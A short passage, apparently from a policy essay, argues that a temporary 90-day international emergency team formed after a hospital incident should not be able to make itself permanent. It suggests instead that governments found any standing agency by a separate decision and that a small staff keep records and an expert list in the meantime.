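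However, some organisational theorists expect staff to look for new tasks when the old ones run out, as Eilstrup-Sangiovanni notes in her review of the research. Governments that agreed to a 90-day team might end up paying for a regulator they would have rejected at the start. The United States would be particularly likely to refuse the next emergency team if the first one became a standing body. The four governments in the hospital case would also be an odd group to run a global agency, since an accident brought them together.

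On balance, a temporary body should not be able to make itself permanent, but governments should be able to found an agency by a separate decision, with its own members, budget and tasks. In the meantime, two or three people at an existing institution could maintain the records and the list of experts. That would keep much of the experience and many of the contacts that Gray considers worth preserving, at a small fraction of the cost of a full team. If governments needed those experts, say, three times in two years, they would have good reason to consider a permanent agency.
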